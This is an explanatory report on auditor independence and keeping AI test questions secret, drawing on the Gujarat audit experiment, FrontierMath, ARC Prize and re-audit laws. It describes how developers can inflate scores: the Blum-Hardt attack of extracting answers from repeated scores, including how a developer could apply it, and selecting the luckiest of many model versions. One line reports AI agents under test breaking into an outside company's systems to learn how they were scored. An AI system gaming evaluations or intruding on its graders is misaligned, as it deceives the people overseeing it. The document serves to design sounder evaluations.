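Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail alone. A plant that still chose its auditor could shop for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the bill. Backchecks would do less to discourage false reports if lenient auditors still won repeat business. A randomly assigned auditor might skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them, and one who was paid generously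 but never checked could keep the fee without taking them.

The accuracy bonus started in the second year, when the other three changes were already in place, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at new-rule plants fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Old-rule plants had no similar jump. Duflo and colleagues take this as non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped. However, when they explained the bonus, they also showed each auditor how accurate its first-year readings had been. Some auditors may have become more careful because they now knew how closely they were being checked.

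Weaker evidence suggests that backchecks mattered too. When the colleges began visiting old-rule plants, auditors who had recently had a backcheck became more accurate at those plants, presumably because they realised the old rules no longer protected them. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra income throughout and still reported differently under each.

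A regulator that copies only the random assignment therefore can't count on an 80% reduction in false reports. The nearest equivalent to a backcheck in an AI audit would be for a second team to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests. The team would have to do this before the developer updates the system, or check for changes between the two rounds with a method such as log-probability tracking. A single repeat would also be a poor basis for a bonus, because the two results could easily differ by chance. Averaging the differences over many audits would reveal an auditor whose results are always too favourable.

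### Extra inspections that found little

Better audits reduced pollution without more audit visits. In an overlapping experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate at which the board's own inspectors visited one group of plants, and assigned the extra inspections at random. The plants complied only slightly more often than before.

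The researchers suspect the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of all plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten visits. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections targeted by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. The board rarely imposed heavy penalties for small violations, so an extra visit to a typical plant carried little threat of punishment.

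Assigning auditors by lottery thus helped, but choosing plants by lottery did little. A company can't influence who reports on it if its auditor is drawn at random, but a regulator that picks its targets at random ignores what it already knows about who is likely to be breaking the rules. An AI regulator that can fund twenty re-tests might therefore use most of them on systems that have attracted complaints or changed recently, keep the dates secret, and draw the auditors by lot. It would still want a few random targets, because its suspicions may be wrong. The Gujarat board's information about pollution was poor, and the model suggests that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

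### From an experiment to a rule

According to 3ie (2019), which funded the research, the board approved a reformed scheme in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015. The approved scheme included random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL reports that software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so that neither the auditors nor the board's officials can influence the match. The plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price. A company can evidently pay for its own audit without choosing the auditor or bargaining over the fee.

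In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules that require projects to be assigned to auditors at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause still lists audits that the project's own proponent assigns. If companies can use that clause to pick their auditors, random assignment will offer less protection than it appears to.

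The experiment lasted two years, so it provides little evidence about whether such a scheme keeps working over the long term. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could weaken if, for instance, the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

### Rotation in company accounts

Financial regulators have mostly let companies choose and pay their own auditors and limited how long the relationship can last. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years, though the audit firm can stay indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had testified in favour of compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it.

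The European Union went further, and since 2016 has required its listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years. Member states may extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the contract out to tender, or to 24 if two firms carry out the audit jointly.

Replacing only the partner preserves more knowledge of the company than replacing the whole firm, because the rest of the team and its files can stay. But the new partner may hesitate to expose a colleague's mistakes, and the firm still wants to keep the client. A new firm has less reason to protect its predecessor, but it has to learn the company's books from the beginning.

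Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), found a benefit from changing partners in China, where the limit is also five years. They used unusual data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as expected when someone new reviews the accounts, and also in the departing partner's last year. The departing partner probably became stricter because a successor was about to see the work, in which case rotation acts as a kind of backcheck. Companies could also have made more mistakes in those years, but it's hard to see why mistakes would cluster around a deadline set by the partner's length of service.

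Results from the United States are less encouraging. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied many listed companies using data from the US audit regulator. On average, they found no decline in audit quality over a partner's term and little sign of improvement after a mandatory change. Audit hours were higher early in a partner's term and fell later, while fees rose, so new partners seem to do extra work that the client doesn't fully pay for at first.

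The two studies measure quality differently and may both be right. American audit firms seem to plan handovers carefully to avoid disruption. They also already faced regular inspections by that regulator, so their partners may have left fewer problems for a successor to correct. If so, rotation should help most where nobody else checks the auditor's work, and AI auditing is closer to that situation than American accounting is.

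Changing the whole firm costs more. Italy has required it since 1975, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues studied listed companies there between 2006 and 2009 in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015). In the first year, new firms worked 17% more hours than normal but charged 16% less than in continuing engagements, and they later more than recovered the discount. Despite the extra hours, the quality of the audited earnings figures was lower in the first three years after a change than later. Earnings quality is an indirect measure of an audit, because it also depends on the company's own accountants.

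### Factory auditors who come back

Auditors who inspect working conditions at factories face a similar problem. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits of suppliers to global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations if a member of the team had been to that factory before, if the team had less experience or training, or if the supplier rather than the buyer was paying.

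Unlike in Gujarat, nobody assigned these auditors at random, so the factories they revisited may have differed from the others in ways the data do not capture. A returning auditor may also find fewer faults because the factory has fixed those from the last visit. But the results fit the idea that familiarity makes auditors less strict, or less likely to notice what they have already seen.

The findings on experience complicate the case for rotation. Bringing in an auditor who is new to the factory should help, but inexperience in the profession is a disadvantage, so a rotation rule that forces companies to hire untrained auditors could do as much harm as good. Moving experienced auditors between sites would work better, as long as enough of them are available.

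### How long should an auditor stay?

Suppose a new auditor finds 60% of an AI system's faults in her first year, while she is still learning how its filters, routing and records work, and 80% in every later year. She reports everything she finds in the first year, but the share she reports falls by 5 percentage points a year as she gets friendlier with the developer. In year two she reports 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of all faults, and in year ten 44%. The table uses these invented figures to show the average percentage of faults she reports over her whole term.

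| Length of term | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faults reported, on average | 60% | 69% | 68% | 65% | 60% |

In this example, changing the auditor every year is as bad as keeping her for ten, and any limit between three and five years gives about the same result. But if backchecks kept her completely candid, a ten-year term would average 78%, and rotation would only waste what she had learned. The best term length therefore depends on how well other safeguards keep the auditor honest. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where a client's affairs take time to learn.

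AI developers replace their models so often that some of an auditor's knowledge would soon be out of date anyway, so less is lost when a new auditor takes over. Her knowledge of the company's logs, release process and past faults may stay useful for longer. The new auditor needs the previous one's questions, settings and saved answers. Without them, she can't tell whether a different failure rate comes from an update or from her own way of testing.

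### Choosing, paying and replacing are separate decisions

Raji and colleagues list selection, payment and rotation as separate parts of an auditor's independence. The systems discussed above combine them differently.

| System | Who chooses | Who pays | Limit on length of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Firm: three years in a row |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, by lot | A central fund | New allocation each year |
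| US listed companies | The company | The company | Lead partner: five years |
| EU listed companies, banks and insurers | The company | The company | Firm: usually ten years |

The first row is evidence against relying on rotation alone. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a plant, a much stricter rule than the EU's, and 29% of readings were still falsely reported as within the pollution limits. Auditors who had to leave one plant still had an interest in pleasing the next. If companies choose their own auditors, rotation replaces one auditor with another that has the same reason to be lenient.

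Credit ratings involve the same conflict of interest, although there are no physical measurements to falsify. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, which would be hard to explain by a difference in methods alone.

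Control over publication can matter as much as control over the auditor's fee. Raji and colleagues cite conflicting accounts of the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a maker of hiring software, as an example of what can happen when the audited company decides how to publish the findings. An auditor assigned by lot and paid from a central fund would still be of limited use if the developer could keep her report secret or quote only the favourable parts.

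For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the developer. Their proposed "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, would come closest to the backchecks in Gujarat if it repeated some of the tests itself instead of only reading the paperwork.

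A lottery also needs enough qualified auditors, and few organisations can yet evaluate the most advanced AI systems. If only three can do the work and one already advises the developer, a draw between the other two gives the developer a 50% chance of getting the one it would have picked. The shortage affects backchecks less, because the second team repeats only a sample of the tests and can use the first team's questions and scoring rules.

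## FrontierMath and the protection of hidden test questions

Even an auditor assigned by lottery can get a misleading result if the company has already seen her questions. Keeping the questions secret requires discretion, but also arrangements for paying for them, checking the answers and deciding who may see them. The mathematics test FrontierMath had problems with all three.

The research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote original problems for it, each with an answer that a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, added in 2025, contains research-level mathematics. Epoch published only 12 problems as samples.

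### A sponsor with access to the answers

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath problems, while most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. OpenAI had also paid for the test. Its contract barred Epoch from revealing this without permission, which OpenAI gave shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement.

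Epoch AI did not disclose who could see the problems until January 2025. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. It would receive the problems in that set but not the solutions. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

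Outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, and a promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule out other uses. For example, a developer could test several versions of a model on them and release the one with the highest score, even though that score would be partly due to luck.

Epoch intended the holdout set to settle such doubts, but it wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3's result. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's figure, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch could not vouch for it until testing the model on the holdout set. In April 2025 Epoch published its own test, in which o3 scored lower than OpenAI had reported. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the two tests may have used different model versions, settings or problems.

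### Scores on seen and withheld problems

In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI later compared the share of problems OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved among those whose solutions OpenAI has with the share it solved among those whose solutions OpenAI lacks.

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
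| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The withheld Tier 4 problems are better protected than those in Tiers 1–3. OpenAI has the text of all 53 withheld problems in Tiers 1–3 and could pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch gave it neither the text nor the solutions for the 20 withheld problems in Tier 4.

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its model should have done better on the problems in the middle column. It scored 10 points higher on them in Tiers 1–3 but 30 points lower in Tier 4. Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant. With so few withheld problems, the 95% range for the 10-point difference runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the result is consistent with either no advantage or a large one.

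The Tier 4 gap is harder to attribute to chance. If the model were equally likely to solve problems in both groups, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. Memorised solutions would produce a gap in the opposite direction, so the withheld problems may simply be easier. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same tendency. Of the eight problems it solved at least once, five were among the 20 withheld, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch could check whether the withheld problems are easier by comparing how a model from a company that has seen neither group scores on each.

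By September 2026, memorisation could no longer plausibly explain OpenAI's Tier 4 results. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, which means the model failed only one of the 41 private problems then in the set. It must therefore have solved nearly all the withheld problems too.

Keeping a solution secret does not ensure that a model will solve the problem by the intended route. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known the preprint existed.

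### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical. All models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed similar.

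If the answer key is wrong, a model can lose a point for a correct solution. These errors made the scores too low, which would have mattered little to a customer who only wanted to know which model was best, but would have misled anyone comparing the scores with a fixed standard. An auditor who used the old version of the test in May and the corrected one in June could have reported an improvement in a model that had not changed. To avoid this, she would have to run the corrected test on the earlier model or, for questions where only the answer key had changed, rescore its saved answers.

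Outsiders had little chance of finding the errors because they could read only the 12 sample problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the problems that OpenAI owned, so an independent reviewer would have needed the consent of a company whose models the test measured. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* adds that people who can't see the questions can't tell what a rise from 30% to 60% means, because that depends on how hard the newly solved problems are.

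A model that gives the same wrong answer as the old answer key may have seen the key, although it could also have made the same mistake as the problem's author. Several such matches would be hard to explain as coincidence.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* later introduced 68 public problems with no known solutions as of August 2026, so there were no answers to hide. Once people publish solutions, Epoch can leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends. This approach would not work for an audit of how models respond to harmful requests, because every developer already knows that the desired answer is a refusal.

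### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, divides its test questions by who may have seen them. Its ARC-AGI-2 test, released in 2025, has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, designed to be similar in difficulty.

| Set | Who may have seen the puzzles | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize and the companies whose servers receive the puzzles | Tests of commercial models |
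| Private | ARC Prize | Competition entries, which run without internet access |

By this classification, FrontierMath's withheld problems are semi-private at best. To test GPT-5 Pro, Epoch entered the Tier 4 problems into OpenAI's web app, so the 20 withheld ones reached OpenAI's servers, though without their solutions. Questions can stay fully private only if the developer lets someone else run its system on their own computers. Competition entrants accept this, but companies that sell access to their models usually don't share the weights. An oblivious audit would not solve this problem, because the provider would still see every question in the pool, though not which ones count.

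Keeping test questions secret also depends on ordinary computer security. In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into an outside company's systems, apparently to learn how they were being scored.

Even a private test set becomes less secret with use. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues noted in *ARC Prize 2024*, a technical report on that year's competition, that four competitions had used the same 100 private puzzles and reported about 10,000 scores to entrants. The entrants never saw the puzzles, but each score revealed a little about the answers.

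### How to extract answers from scores

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses this leak to get a high score without any knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has *n* yes-or-no questions and the organiser reports the score of every submission. The attacker submits *k* lists of random answers and keeps those that score at least 50%. She then submits a final list that answers each question the way most of the kept lists did.

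With 4,000 questions, the kept lists score 50.6% on average. For any one question, each of them is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and a majority vote among many such lists is right more often than a single list. The false gain, as a share of all questions, is approximately

0.23 × √(*k*/*n*),

as long as the gain is small. Making four times as many submissions roughly doubles it. The table shows the expected final score, calculated without the small-gain approximation.

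| Random submissions | Score with 4,000 questions | Score with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 400 | 57% | 69% |
| 1,600 | 64% | 84% |

The attacker has learned nothing that helps with other questions. Blum and Hardt simulated a test with 12,000 questions, of which only 4,000 counted towards the reported score. On the other 8,000, the attacker's final list of answers was still right about half the time. A second hidden set, scored only once at the end, would therefore expose the attack.

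Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse. Blum and Hardt show that the attack still works if the rounding error is no larger than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. For 4,000 questions, that is about 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded to five decimal places.

An AI developer would not need to keep a copy of the questions. Its system could calculate each random answer from the question's text, so that the same question always received the same answer, and later calculate the majority vote in the same way. With 500 yes-or-no questions and twelve monthly scores, the false gain would be only about 3 points, so the attack is serious mainly when the developer can request scores as often as it likes. A developer that tries many versions of its system and keeps every change that raises the score exploits the same leak less efficiently,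 perhaps without realising it.

### Two rules for revealing less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. It rounds the scores it reports to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it shows the entrant the previous best. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the previous best is 80%. If the next submission scores 81%, the entrant still sees 80%, but if it scores 84.3%, the entrant sees 84%.

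The attacker can no longer tell which random lists belong to the better half, because only a new record gives her information, and each record makes the next one less likely. Leaving out constant factors, the Ladder's error is at most

(log *k*/*n*)^(1/3).

Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √*k* by ten but raises this bound by only 26%. A practical version automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's scoreboard.

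The Ladder is weaker if an entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that entrants can still fit their answers closely to a small set of hidden questions.

The Ladder also causes a problem for re-tests, because the score it shows never falls. If an update lowered a system's score from 80% to 60%, the scoreboard would still show 80%. An auditor could use the Ladder for practice scores while a developer prepares its system, but would have to publish the audit result separately.

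*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes the reusable holdout, a method that can report a decline in a system's score. The auditor compares the system's score on the hidden set with its score on an open one. If the difference is below a threshold, she gives the developer only the open score, and the developer learns that the hidden one is close to it. If the difference is larger, she gives the developer the hidden score with a small random error added. She can do this only a fixed number of times, after which she stops answering altogether. The threshold also varies slightly at random, so that the developer cannot work out its exact value.

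Dwork and colleagues tested the rule on 10,000 hidden examples with random labels, for which no method's true accuracy can exceed 50%. They used the hidden examples to help choose 500 variables for predicting the labels, then measured accuracy on the same examples and got over 63%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy was correct to within the threshold of 4 points.

A threshold that wide would be a problem for the auditor whose standard allows a chatbot to answer at most 5% of harmful requests. If the chatbot answers 4% of the open requests and 7% of the hidden ones, the rule will usually report 4%, and the chatbot will seem to pass. She could set a narrower threshold, but would then need more hidden requests. Or she could base her decision on the exact hidden result and tell the developer only whether the chatbot passed. Dwork and colleagues describe a related method, SparseValidate,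 which gives only yes-or-no answers and stops after a set number of failures.

### Does repeated scoring mislead in practice?

The best evidence comes from Kaggle competitions. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test set during the competition, and their scores on a private part decide the winner. If they have fitted their systems to the public part, their scores should be lower on the private part. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little sign of a drop, and where the best submissions did show one, it was typically less than one percentage point.

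The exceptions mostly had small or unusual test sets. One competition's public part had only 90 questions, and another drew all its data from seven people. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally moved together, though both could vary considerably.

These results are compatible with those of Blum and Hardt, who showed what an attacker could do rather than what most entrants try to do. The Kaggle results suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. Kaggle's entrants also know that the private part decides the prize, so they have little to gain from fitting the public part. An AI company that advertises its score on a single hidden set has no such reason for restraint. Kaggle's test sets are also usually much larger. In the four most popular competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined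 in detail, the public part alone had between about 3,000 and 530,000 examples, compared with a few hundred problems in FrontierMath.

Developers can undermine a test more when they have the questions themselves. Researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems, to match GSM8k, a published set that developers had used for years. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares models' scores on the two sets, including these four.

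| Model | Published set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math-7B | 52.9% | 42.8% |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 64.1% | 56.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 64.1% | 59.4% |
| Llama-2-70b | 53.8% | 51.6% |

With about a thousand problems in each set, chance could explain a drop of 2 points but not one of 10. If the new problems had been much harder, all the models should have lost a similar amount, but some families lost little or nothing. These models are long out of date, so the figures don't measure current ones, but they show that a published test can overstate the ability of some developers' models more than others'.

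LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, has no answer key to steal. But Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that developers could still benefit from repeated private testing. They found that some companies could test many unreleased versions and publish the score of only one, and that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above their true level. LMArena disputed parts of the study. New votes on the chosen version would remove the advantage of luck, but not the advantage of tuning a model to what visitors like.

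### The cost of fresh questions

The surest way to stop a hidden set from leaking is to use it once and replace it, but this tempts auditors to use small sets. With 50 questions, the standard error can be as high as

√(0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. A system that scores 50% could then have a true score anywhere between about 36% and 64%. A chatbot that really answers 4% of harmful requests would exceed the 5% limit in about a third of such re-tests, compared with about a tenth when the auditor uses 500 requests.

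An auditor with 500 hidden questions could use 50 new ones in each of ten re-tests, or all 500 every time. Using all 500 reduces the standard error to at most 2.2 percentage points but gives the developer ten chances to learn from the same questions. If the auditor reports only a pass or a fail, reusing all 500 is usually better, provided the questions don't leak from the developer's servers.

New questions can be expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, offered $500,000 in prizes to collect about 2,500 questions, or roughly $200 for each, not counting the cost of checking them. At that price, replacing 500 questions every quarter would cost $400,000 a year. Harmful requests are probably cheaper to write than expert questions. For mathematics, auditors can also use problems from new student competitions if they test the models before the problems enter the training data.

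Replacing all the questions at once makes it hard to tell whether the system has changed or the new questions are easier. If the auditor replaces a fifth of them each time, she can compare results on the rest. She can also publish the retired questions so that outsiders can look for mistakes like those in FrontierMath. She could then correct any earlier results that those mistakes affected.

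## Laws that say when an updated system must be checked again

Lawmakers have tried three kinds of rules for when an updated system must be checked again. New York City uses a calendar trigger, which makes an audit expire on a fixed date whether or not the system has changed. An event trigger requires a new check after a large enough change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a pre-agreed trigger, under which the developer lists planned changes in advance and needs a new check only if it goes beyond them. The European Union combines event and pre-agreed triggers, and Illinois will combine a yearly audit with new published reports after large changes.

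### New York City's one-year limit

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

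If a tool selects 48% of men and 36% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum. In one of the city's sample audits, a tool that rates "culture fit" scores 12 of 16 Hispanic men above the median but only 3 of 12 Asian women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.33. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official Q&A, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no action after such a result, although discrimination laws still apply.

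The law doesn't mention updates. A vendor could replace the model behind a tool the day after the audit, and employers could rely on the old result for the rest of the year, as long as the new version still counted as the same tool. Neither the law nor the city's rules define when an updated tool becomes a new one. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for having an audit, and may not know that the tool has been updated.

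An audit can rely on old data, because auditors must normally use the tool's past decisions about real applicants and the law doesn't limit how old those decisions may be. An audit dated 1 June 2026 could include decisions from January 2025, and employers could rely on it until June 2027. An employer that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other employers' data.

Few companies have published audits. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found results from five companies after enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that decide alone, count for more than any other criterion or overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score the same weight as an interview needs no audit, and outsiders can't see how employers weight the scores.

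The city has also struggled to check the audits that do exist. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review by the state comptroller. The city's enforcement department had found one problem among 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. Fines can reach $1,500 a day, or almost $550,000 for a year of violations, but employers have little reason to fear them if they don't expect to be checked. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, which include asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

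### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The FDA normally requires the maker of a medical device to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for makers who want to retrain their software several times a year. In December 2022 Congress gave makers another option, a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again.

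The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides the plan into three parts. The example used here to explain them is an invented program that flags adult chest X-rays that show a possible collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at them sooner.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | Retraining on images from new X-ray machines to reduce false alarms |
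| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | On 1,000 new adult X-rays, the program must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs and raise no more false alarms than before |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | Retraining might make the program worse on older machines, so the maker tests those separately |

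Suppose the retrained program finds 92% of collapsed lungs and raises fewer false alarms, on both old and new machines. This change is inside the plan, so the maker records the results and releases the new version. If the maker wants to offer the program for children, it has to apply again, even if the program finds 95% of their collapsed lungs, because the plan covers only adults. A retrained version that finds 88% is also outside the plan because, although retraining was on the list, this version failed the test the maker had promised to use.

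The plan resembles the framework of Ajarra and Basu, in which a company tells the auditor which replacements it may adopt. The plan's main strength is that someone outside the company examines the pass mark before anyone knows the result. However, the maker still runs the later tests itself, and the FDA doesn't normally repeat them before release. A maker that retrains until some version passes could benefit from luck, just like a developer that submits many versions to a leaderboard. The guidance recommends keeping test data away from the people who train the model, which helps against accidental fitting but still leaves the data with the company.

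### The EU's "substantial modification"

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a company can sell a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants. The company must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that meets two conditions:

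1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

Article 43 adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment.

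For example, the maker of a ranking tool might document that it will retrain the tool every quarter and keep its accuracy within a stated range. Retraining within that range needs no new assessment. If the supplier of the underlying model retires it and the maker switches to another, the maker must consider whether the unplanned replacement affects compliance. Using the tool to decide whom to dismiss would change its purpose, so the maker would need a new assessment even if the software stayed the same.

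For most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so a new assessment is often not an independent audit. Some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits need an assessment by a notified body, the type of organisation that inspected Poly Implant Prothèse. A notified body's certificates also expire, after at most four years for those systems and five for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

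None of these duties applies yet. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk rules, but its developer may have other duties, which a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 spells out. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model, justifying why the model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, and evidence that the earlier tests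 were misleading.

If the cause is a deliberate change, the developer must finish updating the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the developer must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed. The code comes closer than the other rules to recognizing that a test result can expire even if the weights stay the same. But the developer usually decides whether the justification still holds.

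### Annual audits in Illinois and a register in California

In July 2026, Illinois adopted the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York don't require an independent audit.

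The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety duties, which include publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks. She also assesses the company's internal controls. She may see any material she reasonably needs, but the Act doesn't require her to test a model. A developer that follows a weak framework could receive a good report. Unlike a measured failure rate, though, a finding that a company follows its own procedures may remain true after the company has replaced every model.

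The event trigger applies to a different document, a report that the developer must publish before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. Unlike the EU's Act, the Illinois law doesn't define a substantial modification. The developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a change is large enough. The annual auditor can check whether the developer followed that description, possibly many months after the update.

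California has regulated the auditors instead. Its law of September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law to join a public register from 2029. The law doesn't itself require any company to have an audit.

| | New York City | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | No direct or material indirect interest in the employer or vendor | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
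| Fee that depends on the result | No specific rule | Forbidden | No specific rule, but "reasonable compensation" is allowed |
| Previous work | Nobody who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool | Auditor must disclose conflicts of interest | No audits of the auditor's own work; 12-month wait for certain former employees of the company |
| Official approval of auditors | None | None, but auditors must show competence | Registration, which is not an endorsement |
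| Compulsory rotation | None | None | None |

None of the three laws assigns auditors or pays them from a central fund, so the incentives that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat remain, even in Illinois. California's legislature also dropped a draft rule that would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

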